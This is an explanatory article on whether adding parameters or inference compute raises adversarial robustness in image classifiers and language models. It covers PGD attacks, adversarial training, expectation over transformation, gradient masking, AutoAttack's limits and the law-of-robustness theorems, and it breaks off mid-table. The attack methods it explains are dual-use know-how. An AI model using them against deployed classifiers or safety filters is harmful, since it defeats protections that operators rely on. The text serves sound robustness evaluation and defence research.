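# Does adding parameters or inference compute reliably raise adversarial robustness in neural classifiers?

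## Small perturbations, robust accuracy and the two ways to spend compute

A neural classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training fits to labelled examples. A classifier can label almost every ordinary input correctly and still fail on inputs that someone has deliberately altered, even when the change is too slight for a person to see. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep the right label despite such changes. Researchers have proposed improving it by making the classifier larger or by using more computation on each input. Whether either method works reliably depends a good deal on what one means by robustness and which tradeoffs one counts.

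CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 255. An adversarial perturbation is a list of 3,072 changes, one for each number, that together change the classifier's output from, for example, "horse" to "deer". The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of these changes. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value rise or fall by at most 8. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other value may move just as far, in whichever direction does the most damage. This budget uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest single change. The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so it permits large changes to a few pixels if the rest stay the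 same.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect of such small changes to simple addition. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of its n inputs, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the sum by ε·m·n. For the horse, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that is about 96 times the average weight size, although no value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its ups and downs mostly cancel. A deep network is not one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that its usual building blocks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

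### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label or a particular one, as when an attacker wants malware classified as harmless but not the reverse. Capabilities include what the attacker may change and, separately, how much computation the attacker can use.

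For images, the permitted change is usually a perturbation within a stated norm. Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a narrow picture of real threats, but argue that a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. Withstanding the small changes does not prove that it will withstand the realistic attacks. Text needs another rule because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by a small amount such as 8/255. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) let the attacker append a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the message, ten in two of their attacks and 25 in a third.

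The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each input value. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation against another model and then tries it on the target. This is practical when the attacker can't inspect the target, but it is a poor test of robustness. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that the attack's success depends heavily on how similar the two models are. A classifier may withstand transferred perturbations simply because it differs from the model they were built against, and still have many weaknesses of its own.

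White-box access doesn't help an attacker who uses it badly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, to exploit that defence's particular features. Adaptive attacks are most needed under gradient masking, where gradients become uninformative although damaging perturbations still exist. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks necessary but of very limited use.

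### Scoring a classifier

If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. Suppose an attacker then tries to change each of those 900 answers within the budget and succeeds on 300. The classifier still labels 600 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate is 300 out of 900, or 33%. Howe and colleagues use attack success rate for their classification tasks. They count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, because a wrong answer on any other input might reflect a lack of capability rather than a lack of robustness.

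The three numbers fit together:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

A larger model can have higher robust accuracy just because it has higher clean accuracy. Suppose a small classifier has 75% clean accuracy and a large one 90%, and the attacker breaks one third of the correct answers in both. Robust accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, even though the larger model is no harder to fool on the images it gets right. Robust accuracy and the share of correct answers the attacker breaks are both valid measures, but they measure different things, so a study that reports one can't be compared directly with a study that reports the other.

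The usual measure for image classifiers is robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted for its public leaderboard. Clean accuracy belongs alongside it, because a classifier that gives every input the same label is completely stable but useless.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training is the standard way to produce a robust classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

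$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

Here f_θ is the classifier with parameters θ. The pair (x, y) is an input and its correct label, drawn from the distribution 𝒟 of examples, and 𝔼 is the average over such draws. The perturbation is δ, and the condition under "max" keeps each of its entries between −ε and ε. The loss L grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that most increases the loss on a given input. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

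Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of the attack reads

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

The superscript t counts steps. The gradient ∇_δ L records, for each colour value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus one. The step size α fixes how far each value then moves. Finally the projection Π_ε returns any entry that has left the permitted range to its nearest edge. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, an entry at 7/255 whose gradient is positive moves to 9/255, and the projection brings it back to 8/255. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs the loss;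 the descent is on its negative.)

In adversarial training, this attack runs inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the procedure attacks the current model, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their original labels. Each update makes the old perturbations out of date, so the procedure computes new ones for the next batch. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of size 2/255 from a random start, which is common practice on CIFAR-10, and estimates that such a training iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Testing can require far more attack compute per image. *Stop Walking in Circles!* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) cites a long-standing recommendation of at least 1,000 steps.

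### What an attack can show and what a proof can show

The attacker found no damaging perturbation for the 600 images that survived, but such perturbations may still exist. PGD follows local slopes and can stall, so a better or longer attack may succeed on some of the 600, but it cannot restore any of the 300 already broken. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

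A certificate approaches the true figure from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that no perturbation of a given size changes the prediction on a given input, and the certified radius is the distance the proof covers. Suppose a verifier manages such a proof for 250 of the correctly classified images at the full budget. Then robust accuracy is at least 25%. Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, express the relation as an interval, which in plain terms is

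$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{measured robust accuracy}.$$

In the example, the true robust accuracy is between 25% and 60%, because 350 images have neither a successful attack nor a proof of robustness. Many of these images may be robust, since fast verifiers replace the network with a looser approximation and so fail to certify some robust inputs. Exact verifiers avoid this, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size, which makes them hard to use when studying the effect of size. A certificate also covers only the inputs for which someone has computed it and, as Carlini and colleagues stress, proves nothing about new images.

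Measured robust accuracy can rise either because fewer damaging perturbations exist or because the attack has become worse at finding them. A rise in certified accuracy means that correct classification under perturbation can be guaranteed for more inputs, but this too may happen because the network is easier to analyse, without being any harder to fool.

### More parameters or more inference compute

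The first proposal is to enlarge the network. Research in this area often uses WideResNets, a family of image networks named by their depth and width. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) lists WideResNet-28-10 at 36 million parameters and 10.5 billion arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per forward pass, meaning one run of the network on one image. WideResNet-70-16 has 266 million parameters and needs 77.6 billion FLOPs. The defender therefore needs about seven times as much compute for every pass during training and for every prediction afterward. The white-box attacker's compute rises by the same factor, since each PGD step requires a forward pass and a backward pass through the same network.

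The second proposal leaves the size of the model alone and spends more inference compute. It takes four main forms.

The simplest way to spend more compute at inference is to add random noise to the input many times, classify every noisy copy and return the most frequent label. A hundred copies require a hundred forward passes. This is the idea behind randomized smoothing, which can also supply certificates of robustness.

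An ensemble runs several networks on the same input and combines their outputs. It counts only loosely as "more inference compute" because each member usually needs its own training, so five networks take roughly five times as much compute as one for both training and inference.

A third approach is to adapt at prediction time. In test-time training, the classifier takes a few extra training steps on the incoming input, with an objective that needs no label. Purification instead alters the input, using a generative model trained on ordinary images to make a suspect image more typical before the classifier processes it.

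The newest form is longer reasoning, which applies to language models that generate intermediate text before answering and act as classifiers when asked to choose a label. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) increased the computation these models spend on reasoning, with no adversarial training for the tasks they studied. They see an important difference from smoothing and adversarial training, which both require the defender to know in advance roughly what kind of change to expect. But longer reasoning requires a rule for the model to apply, such as an instruction to disregard all text between two markers. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, call such a rule a security specification, and extra reasoning can help only to the extent that the model can still follow the rule on an input built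 to mislead.

The question is unsettled because published findings differ. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) calls a higher parameter count a "fundamental defensive advantage", but Howe and colleagues found no consistent benefit without safety training. Zaremba and colleagues reported gains from inference compute, but Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) say in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that these gains depend heavily on the adversarial setting.

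### What "reliably" demands

Scale raises robustness reliably only if the gain recurs across tasks, model families and kinds of attack. If the gain appears on photographs of animals but not on road signs, a defender with a new problem cannot count on it.

The gain also has to hold against attacks adapted to the defence. This is a demanding condition for both proposals, because larger networks and repeated passes make every step of an attack require more computation. An evaluator who limits the attacker to a fixed running time may then mistake slowness for robustness. Athalye and colleagues state that if two defences are equally robust and an attack takes one second on the first and ten on the second, robustness has not increased.

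One pass through WideResNet-70-16 takes about as much compute as seven through WideResNet-28-10, so a defender who can run the larger network could instead run the smaller one on seven noisy copies of the image, or train and run an ensemble of seven. The extra training compute could also go toward other uses, such as more data or stronger attacks inside the training loop. When a larger network beats a smaller one trained and run with a fraction of the compute, the result shows that more compute can help, but it does not yet show that adding parameters was the best way to use it.

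## What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison of two classifiers can match them on parameters, training compute, training data or inference compute. It can also match the attacks on them by number of steps or by total compute. A comparison between a large network and a small one cannot match all of these, because the large network needs more arithmetic per pass during training, inference and attacks. The researchers' choice of what to match can change which classifier appears more robust.

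### Seven small networks against one large one

Debenedetti and colleagues list compute figures for two WideResNets. The larger has 7.4 times the parameters of the smaller and needs 7.4 times the compute per forward pass. Seven separately trained copies of the smaller network have 252 million parameters in total and need 73.5 billion FLOPs to classify an image, about 95% of the larger network's figure on both counts. Debenedetti and colleagues count a backward pass as two forward passes, so one attack gradient takes as much compute as three forward passes.

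| Defence | Parameters | FLOPs per prediction | FLOPs per attack gradient | Relative training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 10.5 billion | 31.5 billion | 1 |
| The same network, averaged over seven noisy copies of the image | 36 million | 73.5 billion | 220.5 billion | 1 |
| Ensemble of seven WideResNet-28-10s | 252 million | 73.5 billion | 220.5 billion | 7 |
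| One WideResNet-70-16 | 266 million | 77.6 billion | 232.8 billion | 7.4 |

Suppose the single network has a robust accuracy of 55%, the noisy copies 56%, the ensemble 58% and the large network 60%. These scores are invented, but the storage and compute figures are real. The ensemble gains three points over one of its members, but the large network beats it by two points with almost the same storage, training compute and inference compute. The gain over a single member therefore shows only that seven networks are better than one. The ensemble would have to beat the large network to show that ensembling is a good use of compute. A defender with room for only 36 million parameters can use neither the ensemble nor the large network, and does best with the noisy copies.

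Training compute depends on the number of attack steps and the length of training as well as network size. In adversarial training, each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass, so training on one image with ten attack steps takes about as much compute as 33 forward passes: 30 for the attack and three for the parameter update. (That is eleven times ordinary training; Bartoldson and colleagues estimate nine times, using slightly different accounting.) A single attack step brings the total to six forward passes. Training the small network with ten steps therefore takes about 347 billion FLOPs per image, less than the 466 billion needed to train the large one with a single step. Debenedetti and colleagues trained some of their models for 100 epochs and others for 400. The small network trained for 400 epochs still uses only 54% as much compute as the large one trained for 100. Training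 both for 100 epochs gives the large network more than seven times as much training compute. Research on compute-optimal training looks for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute among network size, attack steps and training length.

The amount of training data can also change the result. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained without synthetic images, robust accuracy depended heavily on the choice of loss function and on whether they averaged the weights during training. Once they added a million synthetic images, those choices mattered less and model size mattered more. A researcher who tests size on the original CIFAR-10 images alone may therefore conclude that it does little, when the larger network only lacked enough data. Generating the synthetic images also takes compute, which Debenedetti and colleagues left out of their totals because it is small next to the compute used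 for training and many training runs can share the same images. That seems reasonable for a public dataset but less so for a defender who has to build a generative model from scratch.

### What the attacker can afford

A thousand attack steps take about 31.5 trillion FLOPs against the small WideResNet and 233 trillion against the large one. If the attacker is limited to 31.5 trillion FLOPs, it can run only about 135 steps against the large network. The large network might then classify more inputs correctly only because the attack stopped early.

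Matching attack compute makes sense for measuring how much compute it takes to attack a classifier, but not for measuring how often a damaging perturbation exists. Carlini and colleagues argue that few reasonable threat models include an attacker who can run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. For a small image classifier, it therefore makes sense to run the attack until more steps no longer help, and to report the compute used separately. Compute is a more serious constraint on attacks against large language models, where researchers may express attack compute as a share of pretraining compute.

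Defences that use randomness raise the attacker's costs in another way. Suppose a classifier adds fresh noise to the image before each pass. A gradient computed from one pass shows how to fool the classifier under that particular noise, and the next pass will use different noise. The usual answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws:

$$g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_{\delta}\,L\big(f(t_j(x+\delta)),\,y\big).$$

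Each t_j is one random draw of the defence's change to the input, such as one sample of noise, and m is the number of draws. PGD then steps in the direction of the sign of g. The random error in g shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

An attacker limited to 1,000 gradients who averages 20 for each step can take only 50 steps. An attacker who skips the averaging can take all 1,000, but many of them may point in poor directions. Either choice can make the defence look more robust than it is. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) tests ensembles that pick one of three networks with different architectures at random for each prediction. Against PGD without averaging, one ensemble had a robust accuracy of 64%, although its members averaged only 30% when attacked individually. AutoAttack with averaged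 gradients reduced the ensemble's robust accuracy to 29%. Robustness had appeared to double entirely because the first attack did not account for the random choice.

Averaging isn't always necessary, however. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. With 50 gradient computations per attack, ten steps with five gradients each fooled the classifier on every image, and so did 50 steps with one gradient each. Over many small steps, the random errors partly cancel without explicit averaging. Boytsov and colleagues likewise found that plain PGD was enough when all three networks shared one architecture, because a perturbation that fooled one tended to fool the others. An evaluator should try both averaging gradients over fewer steps and taking more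 steps with one gradient each.

Gao and colleagues measure an attack's strength by its total number of gradient computations, which is steps multiplied by draws. One step with 100 draws therefore counts the same as 100 steps with one draw. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* explains that attacks with equal counts can still differ in running time. An attacker with enough memory can compute all the draws for a step in parallel, so 20 draws needn't take 20 times as long as one.

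### When gradients mislead

Gradient masking produces the same false impression even when the attacker's budget is not limited. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause it. An operation such as rounding may have no useful gradient, randomness may make a single gradient unreliable, or running a network repeatedly on its own output may make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use. The last two are natural by-products of spending more compute on each prediction, so gains from inference compute deserve particular suspicion.

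Even an ordinary network can mask its gradients by being very confident. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability p_y that the classifier gives to the correct label. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L = (p_y-1)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla z_i,$$

where z_i is the network's raw score for class i and p_i the corresponding probability. If p_y is extremely close to 1, every other probability is close to 0 and the whole expression rounds to zero. A designer can bring this about by multiplying all the raw scores by 1,000, which changes no label and moves no decision boundary. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%, and an attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered that only to 79.7%. Their full set of attacks lowered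 it to 40.2%.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds damaging perturbations that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the attack's success.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

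As Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel by up to half its range can turn any image into the same plain grey square. No classifier can do better than guessing on that square, so accuracy above chance at this limit means the attack is failing.

These five signs can expose a bad evaluation, but an evaluation that shows none of them may still be flawed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test, although the signs don't cover every case of gradient masking.

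### What AutoAttack covers

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove some of these problems without requiring the evaluator to tune anything. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with large steps, halve the step when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss. The other targets each of nine wrong classes in turn, and its loss is a ratio of differences between raw scores, which stays the same when a designer multiplies all the scores by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

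Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the gap was more than ten points for 13. AutoAttack is still a common choice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, uses it on 1,024 images and cites its fixed settings and the diversity of its attacks. But Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defences, and the standard version does not work well on two kinds of defence that use extra inference compute.

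The standard version of AutoAttack is poorly suited to randomized defences because it doesn't average gradients, and FAB stops so close to the decision boundary that a slight random change can undo its work. A separate version for these defences averages 20 gradients per step, but according to Boytsov and colleagues, it contains only gradient attacks, so masking can defeat all of them. To show this, they put a small denoising network in front of an adversarially trained classifier and trained the denoiser very briefly. Against a single protected network, AutoAttack's gradient attacks left accuracy at 92.4%, while adding Square Attack cut it to 41%, a clear sign of masking. When they chose at random among three such networks, that sign almost disappeared, because Square Attack also struggled with the randomness and accuracy stayed at 90.8%. They then built perturbations against the classifiers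 without the denoisers and transferred them to the full defence, which cut accuracy to 18.2%.

Defences that adapt at prediction time are the other problem. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) studied nine, whose predictions took from 2 to 518 times as long as those of the underlying network. One added a layer that solves a differential equation for each input. Its designers had attacked the underlying network with AutoAttack and tried the resulting images on the full defence. But AutoAttack by default returns the original image when it fails, so most of those images were unaltered. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues repeated this test, the defence had a robust accuracy of 60.9%, against 53.9% for the underlying network. When they instead transferred the strongest perturbation found for each image, even where it hadn't fooled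 the underlying network, the defence's accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the underlying network's.

### Spending more until accuracy stops falling

A single robust accuracy figure doesn't show whether the attack had converged. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, and checking that doubling the steps makes no difference. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks generally level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. For a randomized defence, the evaluator has to increase the number of random draws as well as steps.

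In *DRIFT* (2025), increasing the number of random draws per attack step from 5 to 20 lowered a randomized defence's robust accuracy by about 19 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Going from 10 to 20 draws accounted for 6.3 of those points, so even the result at 20 draws may be too high. At a budget of 1/255, the same doubling lowered accuracy by only about one point. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) connects this effect to the quality of the gradient. With more draws, the attack moved closer to the direction it would take if it knew the random values, and accuracy fell, though each extra draw had a smaller effect.

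Published evaluations of purification vary widely in how many gradients the attack computes per image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* used 20 attack steps with 10 draws each, or 200 gradients, to limit computation. *TARO* (2026) used 20 steps with 20 draws, or 400 gradients. It also gave the defence 20 draws, correcting an earlier evaluation that had given the defence more draws than the attacker. This makes the comparison between defences more even but doesn't make the attack strong. *ADBM* (2024) used 200 steps with 20 draws, or 4,000 gradients, and computed them through the whole purification process, whereas *TARO* used a one-step approximation. Under the heavier attack, running purification for more steps made no significant difference to robustness. The extra steps had made the defence slower and harder to attack, but there was little sign that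 they removed damaging perturbations.

A level curve shows only that one attack has stopped improving. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced the purification method DiffPure, reported that accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks levelled off at five draws. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) later compared two ways of computing gradients through DiffPure. Robust accuracy was 74.4% with one and 46.8% with the other, which used a coarser version of the purification process to compute gradients. More draws would not have closed this gap, because it came from how the gradient was computed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly advises evaluators to add attacks that work on different principles from PGD, because close variants of PGD are unlikely to produce very different results.

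### Clean accuracy and the gap

Robust accuracy can rise because a model is better at the task in general. To tell how much of a gain comes from resistance to attack, a reader needs the clean-to-attacked gap (clean accuracy minus robust accuracy), which equals clean accuracy multiplied by the attack success rate.

Two CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's tests rank differently depending on whether the measure is robust accuracy or accuracy lost under attack. A model by Zhang and Wang had 90.0% clean accuracy and 36.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A model by Jang and colleagues had 78.9% and 35.0%. Zhang and Wang's model had 1.6 points higher robust accuracy, but it lost 53 points under attack, compared with 44 for the other model. The attack made it misclassify 59% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 56% for the other model. Its higher robust accuracy came from its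 11-point lead on unaltered images.

The gap also needs careful interpretation because it can widen even when the attack success rate stays the same. In the earlier example, the small and large classifiers each lose a third of their correct answers, but the large one has both higher robust accuracy and a wider gap (30 points against 25). Size therefore appears to help if judged by robust accuracy, hurt if judged by the gap, and make no difference if judged by attack success rate. Readers can work out all three measures only if a paper reports both clean and robust accuracy.

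A defence can also lower the attack success rate by getting vulnerable inputs wrong before any attack begins. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives a toy example in which a classifier must decide whether a number came from a bell curve centred on −1 or on +1, and the attacker can shift the number by 1. Without a defence, clean accuracy is 84.1%, and 59.4% of the correct answers survive the attack. Adding random noise that also shifts the input lowers clean accuracy to 71.1% and raises the surviving share to 70.4%. (The appendix also prints 67.7% for this share, but its formula gives 70.4%.) Multiplying clean accuracy by the surviving share gives 50% of all inputs correct under attack in both cases. The surviving share rose only because the noise made the classifier lose many of the answers that an attacker would have broken anyway. Gao and colleagues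 call this share "robust accuracy", a term that elsewhere usually means the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack, so a reader has to check the definition before comparing numbers across papers.

### Reading a robustness claim

1. What did the comparison match, and is there a plain network of about the same total cost in it?
2. Did both models get the same data, and did the smaller one get a chance to use the training compute it saved?
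3. Did the attack target the complete defence, including its random choices and any adaptation at prediction time?
4. How many gradients did the attacker compute per image, and was accuracy still falling when the attack stopped?
5. Did the evaluators try a gradient-free attack and a transfer attack, and did either break images that the gradient attack couldn't?
6. What is the clean accuracy, and does "robust accuracy" count all inputs or only those the model first got right?

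## Theory: how many parameters a smooth fit needs

Measured robust accuracy depends on how good the attack was. A theorem about every network of a given size avoids that problem because it covers all parameter settings and all perturbations. The main theorems of this kind give a lower bound on the number of parameters a network needs to fit noisy training labels smoothly, meaning without its output becoming steep anywhere. They are the best theoretical reason to expect larger networks to be more robust, although concluding that a smooth fit makes a classifier robust requires several further assumptions.

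### Smoothness and margin

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the steepest rate at which its output changes:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

The denominator is the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, and the supremum is the largest ratio over all pairs of inputs. If Lip(f) = L, moving an input by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r.

A classifier can separate horses from deer with a single output f(x) for each image x, answering "horse" if the output is positive and "deer" if it is negative. The size of the output, |f(x)|, is the margin on that image. If f has Lipschitz constant L, an attacker needs a perturbation of length at least |f(x)|/L to push the output past zero and change the answer. This length is called a certified radius. With a margin of 0.8 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, no perturbation shorter than 0.4 can succeed, however much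 compute the attacker has.

Rescaling a network's outputs changes its Lipschitz constant and its margin by the same factor, so a small Lipschitz constant alone doesn't show that the network is robust. The theorems therefore fix the labels at −1 and +1 and bound how smoothly a network can fit them.

### One neuron per data point

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered networks of the form

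$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}a_\ell\,\psi(w_\ell\cdot x+b_\ell).$$

Each of the k neurons takes a weighted sum of the inputs, applies a fixed function ψ and adds its result to the output with weight a_ℓ. The data are pure noise: n random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each with a coin-flip label. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits all n labels satisfies

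$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge c\,\sqrt{n/k},$$

where c is a fixed positive constant.

Fitting the labels takes only about one neuron for every d data points, where d is the input dimension. For random data of CIFAR-10's size (50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions), that is about 16 neurons. The conjectured Lipschitz constant is then of order √d, or about 55. Lowering it to order 1 takes about 50,000 neurons, one per data point.

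One neuron per point is enough for a smooth fit. Random points in high dimensions lie far apart, so each can have its own neuron, which outputs zero except in a small cap around the point and reaches the correct label at the point itself. This network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. If the conjecture holds, no network with substantially fewer neurons can fit the points as smoothly.

Bubeck and colleagues proved special cases, such as n close to d, and ran a small experiment. They trained networks with either n neurons or 10n/d neurons and recorded the largest gradient at randomly chosen points. This maximum stayed roughly constant as d grew in the networks with n neurons, but rose roughly in proportion to √d in the smaller ones.

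*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved the conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative sums and leave positive ones unchanged) and other piecewise-linear neurons. The conjecture was hard to prove because it allows weights of any size. Each ReLU neuron bends the function along one flat surface, and bends along different surfaces can't cancel. Shmalo uses this to show that a network with Lipschitz constant L can't have a bend sharper than 2L, however large its weights are. The argument doesn't carry over to smooth ψ, for which part of the conjecture remains open.

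### The general theorem

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a version for almost any model with p adjustable parameters, including deep networks. The proof requires that the parameters not be astronomically large, that a small change in them make only a small change in the output, and that the inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry or from a mixture of such distributions.

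The labels must also contain some noise. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input. Suppose 10% of the labels, chosen at random, have the wrong sign. For an input whose true label is +1, the best prediction under squared error is 0.8, and the remaining variance is 0.36. With enough data, a model whose training error is well below 0.36 must have fitted some of the individual wrong labels.

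Let η be the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level. (Bubeck and Sellke write ε for this margin, which has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) With high probability, every function in the model class satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\eta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where ≳ leaves out constants and logarithms. Since σ is at most 1 here, this implies the simpler bound η√(nd/p). A two-layer network with k neurons has about kd parameters, which gives back the √(n/k) of the conjecture. For a Lipschitz constant of order 1, the model needs about nd parameters, or d for every training example.

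### Why a smooth function struggles to fit noise

Isoperimetry is easiest to picture on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. Take any region that covers half the surface. Almost all of the other half lies within a distance of order 1/√d, or about 0.02, of that region. A slowly changing function therefore has little room to differ between the two halves. The formal condition is that, for every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L,

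$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right),$$

where 𝔼f is the function's average output and c is a constant of the distribution. With L = 1, c = 1 and d = 3,072, the output is more than 0.1 from its average on fewer than one input in two million.

The proof is simplest for coin-flip labels and an exact fit.

1. Fix one function before drawing the data. To fit the labels, it must output +1 on about half the points and −1 on the rest. Because its output barely varies, at least one of these values is very rare, with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly n/2 independent points would all have to land in that rare region, so the chance of a fit is at most about exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants.

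2. Now let the model choose among N functions. The chance that at least one fits is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which is N·exp(−nd/L²), or exp(log N − nd/L²). This step is a union bound. A fit is likely only if log N is at least of order nd/L².

3. A network with real-valued parameters offers infinitely many functions, but most are almost identical to others. Rounding each parameter to one of 1,000 values leaves a finite net of 1,000^p networks, and each original network behaves much like one of them. Now log N is about 6.9p. A finer net only changes the factor of 6.9, and only slowly.

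4. A fit therefore requires p to be at least of order nd/L², which rearranges to L of order √(nd/p) or more.

Bubeck and Sellke show that if a function fits the data only partially but its error is below the noise level, its outputs must correlate with the noise in the labels. A nearly constant function can't meet this requirement, and the rest of the argument is the same as before.

The third step needs the limit on parameter size because, without it, a single parameter could index an enormous list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that does this with one adjustable parameter. It fits at least three quarters of the labels even when n grows exponentially with d, and its Lipschitz constant stays of order d^1.5.

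The bound can't be improved, except by constant and logarithmic factors. A model with about nd parameters can store every training point and place a small bump at each. A model with fewer parameters, p, can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions, but the projected points lie closer together, so the bumps must be steeper by a factor of about √(nd/p). The bound still applies if a large network is compressed so that only s of its p parameters are nonzero, with s replacing p up to a logarithmic factor.

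### The numbers for CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet

The table gives √(nd/p) for the two WideResNets compared earlier, leaving out η, constants and logarithms.

| Training images | n·d | 36 million parameters | 266 million parameters | Parameters needed for a value of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
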